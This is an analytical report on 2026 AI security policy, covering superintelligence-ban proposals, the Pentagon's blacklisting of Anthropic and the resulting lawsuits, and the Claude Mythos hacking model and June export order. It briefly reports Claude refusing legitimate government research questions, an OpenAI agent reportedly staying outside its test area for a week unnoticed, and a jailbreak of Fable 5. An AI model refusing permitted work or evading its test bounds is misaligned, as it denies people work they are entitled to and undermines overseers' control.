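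Experts disagree, however, about when superintelligence might arrive. Tarassenko told the Lords that Yann LeCun, another leading researcher, thinks it is a long way off and won't come from language models. O'Brien reported in October 2025 that companies sometimes exaggerate what their products can do, which feeds investment and alarm. Tegmark conceded that much was overhyped, but said that AI had advanced faster over four years than most people predicted. Later events support Tegmark's view. A House of Lords Library briefing from early 2026 reported that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but in July, according to Ahmed, an OpenAI agent had reportedly been outside its test area for a week before the company noticed.

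Wolfsthal and Browne know how governments negotiate and monitor arms agreements, and Shanahan knows how an armed force adopts AI. Their judgement should therefore count for more on whether a treaty could work than on whether one is needed. But most of what they have endorsed or signed is about the need for one. Only Browne has set out a plan, in which Britain would ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states.

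### A widely shared fear and a contested ban

The call to ban superintelligence has signers from both major American parties, including seven former members of Congress, and from most of the main British parties. The sponsors of legislation for a ban are a narrower group. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, as the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Democrats including Greg Casar and Yassamin Ansari introduced the House version on 24 September.

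The proposed ban has had less success in law and policy. Both American bills went to committee, the Trump administration has ruled out even mandatory licences for new models, and the British government opposes Sobel's bill. Miotti reports that Vice President JD Vance has told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", but that is far from proposing a ban.

Serving officials, at least in Britain, accept the fear of losing control of AI more readily than calls for a halt. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, has warned that AI systems might evade human control, according to the House of Lords Library. At the start of December 2026, Burnham warned in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI improves itself without human direction. He wants the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to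 agree that humans must always keep control. His proposed guardrails involve openness about risks, incident reports and independent checks on developers, but no ban.

Several opponents have addressed the substance of the campaigners' case. Tarassenko and Neville-Jones took the danger seriously and explained why they preferred other remedies. The British government's first reply to the bill was much less substantial, but Burnham's guardrails are an alternative that the campaigners can now debate.

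## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over weapons and surveillance

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk to national security after the company refused to drop two limits on the military use of Claude, a model the government already used. In early 2026 retired generals, former service secretaries and a former CIA director took the company's side against the serving defence secretary. They were objecting to their government's current conduct, whereas the officials who backed a halt to superintelligence were warning about a technology that nobody has built.

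### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who later heard the company's lawsuit, described the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top secret work. Its users had a special version, Claude Gov, whose rules were looser than the commercial version's and allowed offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what military users typed, or alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

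In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft clauses by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

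Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Anthropic's main worry about surveillance was that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. Better engineering could one day make AI reliable enough for such weapons, but it would also strengthen the objection to surveillance.

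Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could let an enemy sabotage military systems. It might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. According to O'Brien (2026), in *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*, Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that the company was a danger and the other that Claude was essential.

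On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and said no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He formally made the designation on 3 March, under two separate laws. On the morning of 4 March Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language, and wrote that "we are very close here".

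More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

### Shanahan on reliability

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, called Anthropic's two limits "reasonable", O'Brien reports, although he might have been expected to back Hegseth. He led Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, when employee protests persuaded Google not to renew its contract. Shanahan acknowledged this history, but wrote on social media that he was more sympathetic to Anthropic than he had been to Google in 2018. He also said that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude, were "not ready for prime time in national security settings".

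The AI critic Gary Marcus republished a second comment by Shanahan in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. According to Marcus, Shanahan wrote that no company's large language model, in its current form, belongs in a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and added, "It's ludicrous even to suggest it."

Shanahan was judging only language models as they were at the time, not missile defence systems that follow fixed rules or drones that only recognise images. He could therefore accept Robert Work's argument that better targeting would save civilians and still oppose letting Claude fire weapons.

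Nearly 50 Google and OpenAI employees, whose technical knowledge was more recent than his, agreed with him. They told the court that the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", as Lima-Strong and Hendrix report. The employees were arguing against their companies' commercial interest, because Google and OpenAI stood to win the work that Anthropic lost.

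The Pentagon did not dispute any of this. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no wish to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. Shanahan's argument is a good reason for the limit on weapons, but the Pentagon objected mostly to a supplier setting it.

### What the letter and the court briefs argued

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026) reproduces a letter sent on 5 March to the leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees. At least 16 of its 35 signers had held military or national security posts. The signers defended Anthropic's two limits, on weapons and surveillance, as "not fringe positions", but devoted more of the letter to the Pentagon's conduct.

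They argued that the legal power to label a company a supply chain risk exists to keep out companies "beholden to Beijing or Moscow", and that using it on an American company over a contract was a category error. They also called the limit on autonomous weapons "consistent with the laws of armed conflict", which is a weaker claim than saying the laws require it. Those laws require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid excessive harm.

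On civil liberties, the signers cited the Fourth Amendment and an international treaty on civil and political rights. Parnell had said that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, which would make Anthropic's limit redundant. The best answer to him is the signers' request that Congress "close loopholes". If an agency can legally buy Americans' location records and have a model analyse them, a contract for "all lawful uses" allows it to do so.

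Competition with China is usually an argument for giving the Pentagon what it wants, but here the signers used it against the Pentagon. They wrote that the United States was in "an AI race it cannot afford to lose" and that blacklisting a leading developer weakened the country. One signer, the retired rear admiral Mark Montgomery, also signed the June letter demanding tighter chip controls. The two positions are consistent, since he wants American companies strong and Chinese ones short of chips. The argument is only a moderately strong criticism of the Pentagon, however. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI also held military contracts, so the armed forces were not losing access to AI altogether.

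Twenty-two former senior military officials warned in a brief to the San Francisco court that "sudden uncertainty" about a technology built into many military systems could disrupt planning and endanger soldiers during operations. AM 920 The Answer's *Microsoft and retired military chiefs back AI company Anthropic in court fight* lists among them Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, and Thad Allen, the Coast Guard admiral who led the response to Hurricane Katrina. Others had run the army, navy and air force. The United States was by then at war with Iran. Until shortly before, Claude had been the only model of its kind approved for classified military networks, so replacing it quickly would have been hard.

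They mainly objected to the abuse of power. They accused Hegseth of "retribution against a private company that has displeased the leadership" and argued that government actions without a legal basis weaken a military grounded in the rule of law. In April, former service secretaries told the appeals court in Washington that it was dangerous for the military's civilian leaders to warn other businesses away from a company for reasons unrelated to security, according to MLex's *Former US military secretaries say designating Anthropic risk weakens military* (2026). Leon Panetta, who ran the CIA and then the Pentagon under Barack Obama, filed a joint brief with the Institute for Security and Technology.

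A separate group of former senior national security officials asked the court to stop the designation, calling it "punishment, not agency process". They cited the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish someone without a trial. The Society for the Rule of Law quotes them as accepting that the Pentagon may refuse to buy from Anthropic if it prefers a different product, and they did not ask the court to make the armed forces accept the two limits.

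None of these former officials had seen the Pentagon's full reasons when they wrote in March, and the Pentagon might have had secret evidence against the company. The record the government later gave Lin's court contained no such evidence. She found that the whole rationale was in a single four-page memorandum that Michael wrote three days after the first announcements.

### The Pentagon's case

Michael warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The government later backed away from that claim, because Anthropic cannot access a model that the Pentagon has installed. But the company still decides in training what Claude will refuse to do, and each new version may refuse different things. The Pentagon tests a new version before using it, but no test can cover everything that might happen in a war.

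Claude had refused legitimate government work before. In 2025 the commercial version rejected some questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use.

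In his most serious complaint, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. The company may have meant this as flexibility, and it wrote in March that operational decisions are "the role of the military". But an officer facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company's approval. If Michael's account is accurate, the Pentagon was right to reject that arrangement.

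Shanahan's point about reliability also supports the Pentagon. A model too unpredictable to choose targets may also refuse an order unpredictably. But the sensible response to that danger is to avoid depending on Claude, which the Pentagon could have done by ending the contract. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic went much further than the danger required.

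The Pentagon also argued on democratic grounds. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and said that the president and the American people should decide instead of "unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made the same case more calmly. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses".

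The former officials agreed with Hegseth that elected officials should decide, but differed over which ones. They wrote in their letter that setting and enforcing the limits should be "the responsibility of Congress", not the outcome of a contract dispute. Hegseth's "all lawful uses" clause leaves the choice to the executive wherever Congress has passed no law, and AI can now do many things that Congress has never considered.

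### A retired officer against the company

Scott Rutter, a retired army lieutenant colonel who commanded an infantry task force in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, was much more critical of Anthropic. In Small Wars Journal's *Selective Virtue* (2026), he points out that Amodei has predicted AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, yet the company keeps building and selling it. Anthropic also supplied AI for the campaign against Iran, in which American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,700 targets in the first 72 hours. Rutter calls the company's limits "risk management dressed as moral philosophy".

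The point about jobs has little to do with weapons, since a company can be wrong about employment and right that Claude should not choose targets. A company can also consistently help analysts in a war while refusing to let a machine decide whom to kill. Rutter's stronger objection is that the country now settles its rules for military AI through private contracts. When Anthropic refused, OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, so one company's refusal protects the public only until the Pentagon finds another supplier.

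Rutter called Anthropic's concerns legitimate and did not defend the Pentagon's demands either. He said the company's two positions reflected "mainstream consensus" among security scholars, ethicists and legal experts. He proposed an independent panel of technologists, serving and retired commanders, lawyers and members of Congress to write binding standards, including the minimum human control required for lethal systems. His proposal is close to what the March signers wanted from Congress.

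The docket reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows only one outside brief, Thayer's, that the Washington court accepted in support of the Pentagon before it ruled. No group of retired officers filed a brief on the Pentagon's side. This suggests that the company had more support among former officials who chose to speak, but those who agreed with Hegseth had less reason to speak because government lawyers were already making his case.

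### Petraeus and the human "on the loop"

David Petraeus, a retired army general who directed the CIA in 2011 and 2012, expects autonomous weapons whatever happens to Anthropic's contract. At a conference held by the broadcaster NDTV, he said, "The human is not in the loop anymore. The human is on the loop." A person on the loop supervises a system that can act without approval for each strike.

Petraeus described an AI agent that monitors a combined picture of the airspace from radar and acoustic sensors. When the agent detects an enemy drone, it chooses an interceptor and may launch it without human approval. The interceptor then finds and destroys the drone by itself. He said such systems were still at an early stage, even in Ukraine, and that they raise "enormous ethical issues".

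Petraeus and Shanahan do not contradict each other, because Petraeus was making a forecast and Shanahan was judging whether today's models are fit for the job. But if Petraeus is right, a rule that a person must approve every attack will come under growing pressure, because a defender facing hundreds of drones will not have time to approve each shot. Destroying a drone in the air puts few people at risk, though, so we can learn little from his example about whether a machine should attack a building or a group of men on a road.

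Supervision also works only if the supervisor can notice a problem in time to intervene. Danzig's doubts about the human in the loop therefore apply even more to someone supervising a hundred decisions at once than to someone approving one.

Serving commanders still promise closer human control than Petraeus expects. In March, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

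### Two rulings on the same company

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws against it. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March while she considered the case, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She wrote that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics," and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond first.

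The law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not meet that definition. The Pentagon also admitted to procedural errors, and its record lacked the legally required account of which milder measures it had considered. Its conduct weakened its case too, because Hegseth had proposed treating Claude as essential days before calling Anthropic a threat, and agencies later began using the company's newest model, Mythos. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

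On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation falls under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Trump nominated both judges in the majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao. Writing for both, Katsas saw "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

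Katsas accepted the Pentagon's argument about reliability, citing the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the evidence the majority relied on, including Claude's refusal to answer government researchers and the claim that Anthropic had objected to a military operation. That evidence is thin, since Anthropic had helped to fix the refusal problem and denied making the objection. But the judges asked only whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in his favour because national security was at stake.

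Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a nominee of the Republican president George H.W. Bush, dissented. According to Steptoe, she thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent, which nobody had shown.

Both rulings can stand because a company with good motives can be a risk under one law and not under the other. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The rulings are harder to reconcile on retaliation. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment, and cited Michael's complaint that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Washington majority concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its advocacy, had prompted the designation. The two causes are difficult to separate because Anthropic refused the term in public. Lin's reading seems stronger on one point,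 because the government told her that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever contract it signed, which implies that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the alleged risk.

The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own work and tell contractors to do the same, but Lin's order still protects Anthropic's business with the rest of the government and its commercial dealings with military contractors. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government "only had to win once" to create legal risks for contractors who rely on Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could now use the 2018 law against any domestic company whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants to do.

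On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, including by the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly important legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to reconcile with the effect on other suppliers. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. In California, the government's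 appeal against Lin's first order had been on hold while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit.

### Writing the weapons limit into law

Congress could settle much of this by passing the rules the March signers requested. In June 2026, before the House Armed Services Committee worked on the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, three campaigners asked for a limit on autonomous weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Ahead of NDAA Markup, NatSec and AI Leaders Call for Human Oversight* identifies them as Brad Carson, a former army general counsel who had also signed the March letter; Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI policy director; and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI.

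They wanted a human operator to approve each target and the decision to engage it, "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". The time condition matters most because it would rule out a tired officer clicking through a machine's list. Their proposal is stricter than the commission's 2021 position, which let a human authorise an attack without approving every later step. Whether it would forbid Petraeus's interceptor depends on whether shooting down an unmanned drone counts as using lethal force.

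The campaigners presented their request as support for Vice President JD Vance, who had said the week before that humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. They also had a poll in which 75% of Americans wanted meaningful human judgement in decisions to use lethal force. But the alternative offered was leaving them "entirely to AI", which even the Pentagon says it does not want. The poll does not show whether people would require human approval of every target if that made American forces slower than an enemy's.

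The bill's nuclear provision has made more progress, but it covers only launch decisions, while Carson's rule would have to cover every AI-enabled weapon that can kill. The June request covered weapons but not surveillance, although only a law can close the loopholes that worried the March signers.

The principle that humans should decide whom to kill is mainstream on every one of the four tests except law, because Vance, Cooper and Parnell endorse it as readily as Hayden and Shanahan do. The limit on surveillance has similar support as a slogan, but there is much less agreement about what it covers. The idea that a company may impose either limit on the armed forces is far more contested, and the former officials who defended Anthropic mostly didn't argue for it.

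## Claude Mythos and the fear of AI cyberattacks

In April 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, while the Pentagon was trying to keep the company out of its supply chain. Anthropic had not released the model to the public because it was so good at breaking into software. Over the next four months, former White House advisers, intelligence chiefs and senators from both parties described AI hacking as a danger to national security. They disagreed mainly about what the government should do.

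### What Mythos could do, and for whom

Breaking into a computer system requires a flaw in its software and an exploit, which is a working way to use that flaw. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), Mythos could reportedly find flaws and develop exploits for them by itself, even when the flaws were previously unknown. Such flaws are especially dangerous because the software's makers have had no chance to fix them.

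The same skill helps defenders, since a company that finds its own flaws first can fix them. Anthropic therefore announced Mythos on 7 April alongside Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to secure their systems. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026), a security blog's review of the reporting, says the programme had roughly a dozen named partners in April, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase. By mid-June it had about 150 partners in at least 15 countries.

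This head start could only be temporary. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and no company can take it back. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* estimates that such models trail the leading companies' models by six to eight months. Yusuf Mahmood's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the average gap at three months.

Concern soon spread beyond the security agencies. On 21 April Kevin Warsh, Trump's nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, told senators that the central bank should be forward-looking about models like Mythos, according to FedScoop's *Fed needs to be proactive on cyber risks from AI models* (2026). In May the Republican senator Jim Banks (2026) praised the administration for managing the "novel security threats" posed by Mythos and similar systems. The Fortune commentary drew a different lesson from Mythos,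 blaming an AI industry built on closed systems, which leaves the Pentagon buying capabilities it does not control. More open systems would reduce that dependence but also give attackers similar abilities sooner.

### A remark about classified systems

On 11 June Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos had got into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's force for hacking and network defence. The hearing was probably the Senate Banking Committee's on AI, where Feith testified about chips.

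Shashank Joshi quoted Warner's remark in The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic's most advanced AI models*, and social media users soon turned it into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Yellow's *Mythos NSA Hack Claim Goes Viral* reports that security executives disputed that claim. Warner was describing an authorised test, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. The NSA's own testers had reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in the agency's networks. Joshi wrote that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions", and regretted quoting the remark without caveats.

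Even as a description of a test, the remark is incomplete. Warner was repeating a private conversation, and the NSA has not published any results. Rudd had led the agency for only three months, after a career in special operations. Nobody has said whether the testers attacked live systems or copies, or what access Mythos had at the start. A tester who starts with a valid login skips much of what an intruder would have to do. The remark is therefore decent evidence that Mythos made skilled testers much faster, but weak evidence that an outsider could use it to enter secret networks.

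Warner was arguing that the government should require tests of advanced models before release. Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America* gives a longer version of the remark, in which Warner added "thank God it was Anthropic" and warned against relying on "a less ethical CEO" to test voluntarily.

### Eighteen days offline

The White House had already considered such a requirement. In early May it was weighing an executive order to increase oversight of new models. New York Times journalists Sorkin, Warner and colleagues (2026) asked in *Behind the White House's Potential Rethink on A.I* whether AI should have an equivalent of the agency that approves medicines. Meanwhile, Commerce officials and the intelligence agencies were fighting over who should be in charge, according to Zvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*.

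Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It told three departments to develop classified tests of AI's cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for companies, the chair of a House cybersecurity subcommittee said in a hearing that Tech Policy Press transcribed. Under the framework, companies would show the government their most advanced models shortly before release. Senator Mark Warner called the order a belated rehash of proposals from the Biden administration and Congress in his office's *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later told Warner that it "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety", according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

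Ten days later the administration abandoned the voluntary approach. On 9 June Anthropic had publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that limited hacking. Amazon researchers reportedly found a jailbreak, a way to get the model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to Bessent, according to Martijn Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

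On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign staff. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June.

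Accounts of the reason differ. David Sacks said the government had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable, and that "Dario refused". Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter did not specify the concern, and that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws. Katie Moussouris, an authority on software flaws who reviewed Amazon's paper, thought the techniques mainly helped defenders, so blocking them would make the model worse at protecting systems. According to CyberScoop, older Claude models and Chinese open-weight ones could already do what the paper described.

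The CyberSec Guru describes press reports that officials were alarmed about SK Telecom, a South Korean company in Project Glasswing with suspected ties to China. If the jailbreak was the only problem, the order was far too broad. If officials worried about who had access to Mythos itself, limiting foreign access makes more sense. But the order also cut off close allies, including Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities.

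The legal basis was also weak. The government relied on a 2018 export law, but Rasser cites an analysis in the Harvard Law Review pointing out that when a foreigner uses a model on American servers, the software never leaves the country. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June.

Some former officials doubted that the order would work. Cynthia Kaiser, formerly of the FBI's cyber division, told The Economist that hackers can buy American identities on the black market. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, expected every country to ask what it needed "to achieve sovereignty". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argued in Lawfare that export controls could not stop advanced AI from spreading, but that the United States could regulate it better at home.

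Other critics blamed Anthropic for scaring the government into acting. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times word count of the company's public statements in 2026. About five words in every thousand concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, roughly eight times OpenAI's rate. The count does not show whether Anthropic exaggerated the risks.

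The order is a clearer case of securitisation than the campaign for chip controls. The government cited a threat it did not describe, and used its power over exports to stop an American company from serving American customers. The executive acted before any audience could accept or reject its claim, and Congress and the allies learned of the order when the public did.

### "Not years, it is months"

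On 22 June, with both models still offline, the heads of six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they expected frontier models to exceed industry expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They also expected breaches, but did not predict that AI would overwhelm defences in general.

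The agencies addressed business leaders more than governments. They advised companies to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, install patches faster, replace unsupported software, control who has access and rehearse for a breach. They admitted that "these actions are not new". CyberScoop notes that the agencies cited no secret sources, but that outside experts had been giving similar warnings for months.

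Republican Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, presented the same warning as a matter of competition. He said China was months, "if not now weeks", from matching American frontier AI, and wanted federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators to use American models to find flaws before adversaries did. The agencies that issued the warning had described a shared maintenance problem and never mentioned China.

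CIA director John Ratcliffe made the most alarming comparison, saying it "would not be misplaced" to call frontier models' capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons" (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). He was speaking at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington on 30 June, the day the Commerce Department lifted its controls, and referred to talks with the president's security and economic advisers.

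The news agency AFP took this as support for the administration's tougher line on model releases, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh. But Ratcliffe's prepared text does not call for limits on releases. Most of it is about getting technology to CIA officers faster. He said that buying and checking a new product had often taken three years or more, and that the agency had now completed nearly 400 acquisitions in six months. "We can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach," he said. Des Browne also compared AI with nuclear weapons, but he was arguing for a ban, which is close to the opposite of Ratcliffe's conclusion. Readers can therefore infer little about the policy a speaker wants from the comparison alone.

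### What former advisers asked for

Two former White House advisers had already raised the alarm. On 4 May, Dean Ball (2026), who had worked on AI policy for Trump, and a co-author argued in a New York Times essay, *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough*, that AI posed "immediate risks to national security" and that Washington had no strong plan. They expected AI to outpace a "distracted and sclerotic" government unless policy changed. AI Law Wiki (2026) identifies the co-author as Ben Buchanan, who advised Joe Biden on AI. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* recounts that he served in the White House that introduced the chip controls.

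By July, Ball was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). He argued that month that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier AI, a view that suits his employer's business. The May essay is harder to explain by OpenAI's interests, because compulsory audits would constrain OpenAI too, although a large company can afford them more easily than a small rival.

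Rasser, a former CIA officer, wrote in War on the Rocks on 23 July that the government had no trusted way to evaluate a dangerous model, and no measured response when it found one. It could either do nothing or use emergency powers and private pressure. He avoided siding with Anthropic. Even if the government's technical case was sound, he argued, it should have gone through a proper process instead of "opaque wrangling" that took one company's word over another's.

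The main requests in these months were:

- Ball and Buchanan wanted tighter export controls on advanced chips and compulsory safety audits of frontier models.
- Mahmood, an analyst at the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, wanted agencies to test frontier models independently. He also wanted stronger export controls and the means to track and "potentially disable" foreign projects that develop dangerous capabilities.
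- Warner introduced a bill in July that would require government testing of the most advanced models, as Curi (2026), in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, reports.
- Rasser wanted Congress to create a security review agency for AI, with its own emergency powers, proper funding and protection from industry influence. He also wanted allies eventually to recognise one another's reviews.

Despite their authors' political differences, all four proposals would have someone other than the developer examine the most capable models. Ball, Buchanan and Warner would make this compulsory, while Executive Order 14409 left the decision to the companies.

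Critics usually object that the industry would capture an agency like Rasser's, or that whoever held power would use it against enemies. Rasser replied that June had already shown both dangers. A competitor's unverified claim had helped to take two models offline, and the government had been in a bitter dispute with their maker since February. His reply shows that the existing arrangement is bad, but not that a new agency would be better. A president might use a permanent agency to punish a company, so the outcome would depend on who could appoint and dismiss its leaders and whether courts could review its decisions.

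### The senators' complaint

On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The signatories included Warner, as well as Mark Kelly and Kirsten Gillibrand, who had both proposed limits on military AI. The senators accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns in June, but objected that its standards were "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable".

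The senators asked nine questions and wanted answers within 30 days. They asked which legal powers the government would use, who would decide, and how a company could challenge a decision or submit technical evidence. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. That distinction was central to the June dispute, in which Anthropic said the problem was an isolated jailbreak and the government responded as though it were an unacceptable capability.

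They had other reasons to worry about secrecy. On 26 June OpenAI had limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration. The Economist reported that the administration had also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that vets frontier models, to stop publishing reports.

The senators argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. They pointed out that the share price of a Chinese AI company on the Entity List roughly doubled after the June order. This is weak evidence because share prices reflect investors' expectations, and other news may have affected this one. Their stronger example was a company whose network OpenAI models compromised in July. It had to investigate with a Chinese model because the safeguards on American models interfered with the work.

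No Republican signed, and Warner was making AI a central issue in his re-election campaign. But Rasser had made much the same criticism two weeks earlier without any party's backing. The senators also wanted Congress to write the framework into law, which would limit a Democratic president too.

### How well the evidence supports the alarm

Much of what people said about Mythos in its first months is hard to check. Anthropic said the model had found flaws in every major operating system and browser it was tested on. According to the blog The CyberSec Guru, the UK AI Security Institute judged the model a meaningful step up on expert-level hacking tasks. That judgement counts for more because the institute does not sell the model. Exact scores circulated online, but the blog's author could not trace them to Anthropic or the institute. Some websites described one of the model's discoveries as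 a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, while others described it as a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

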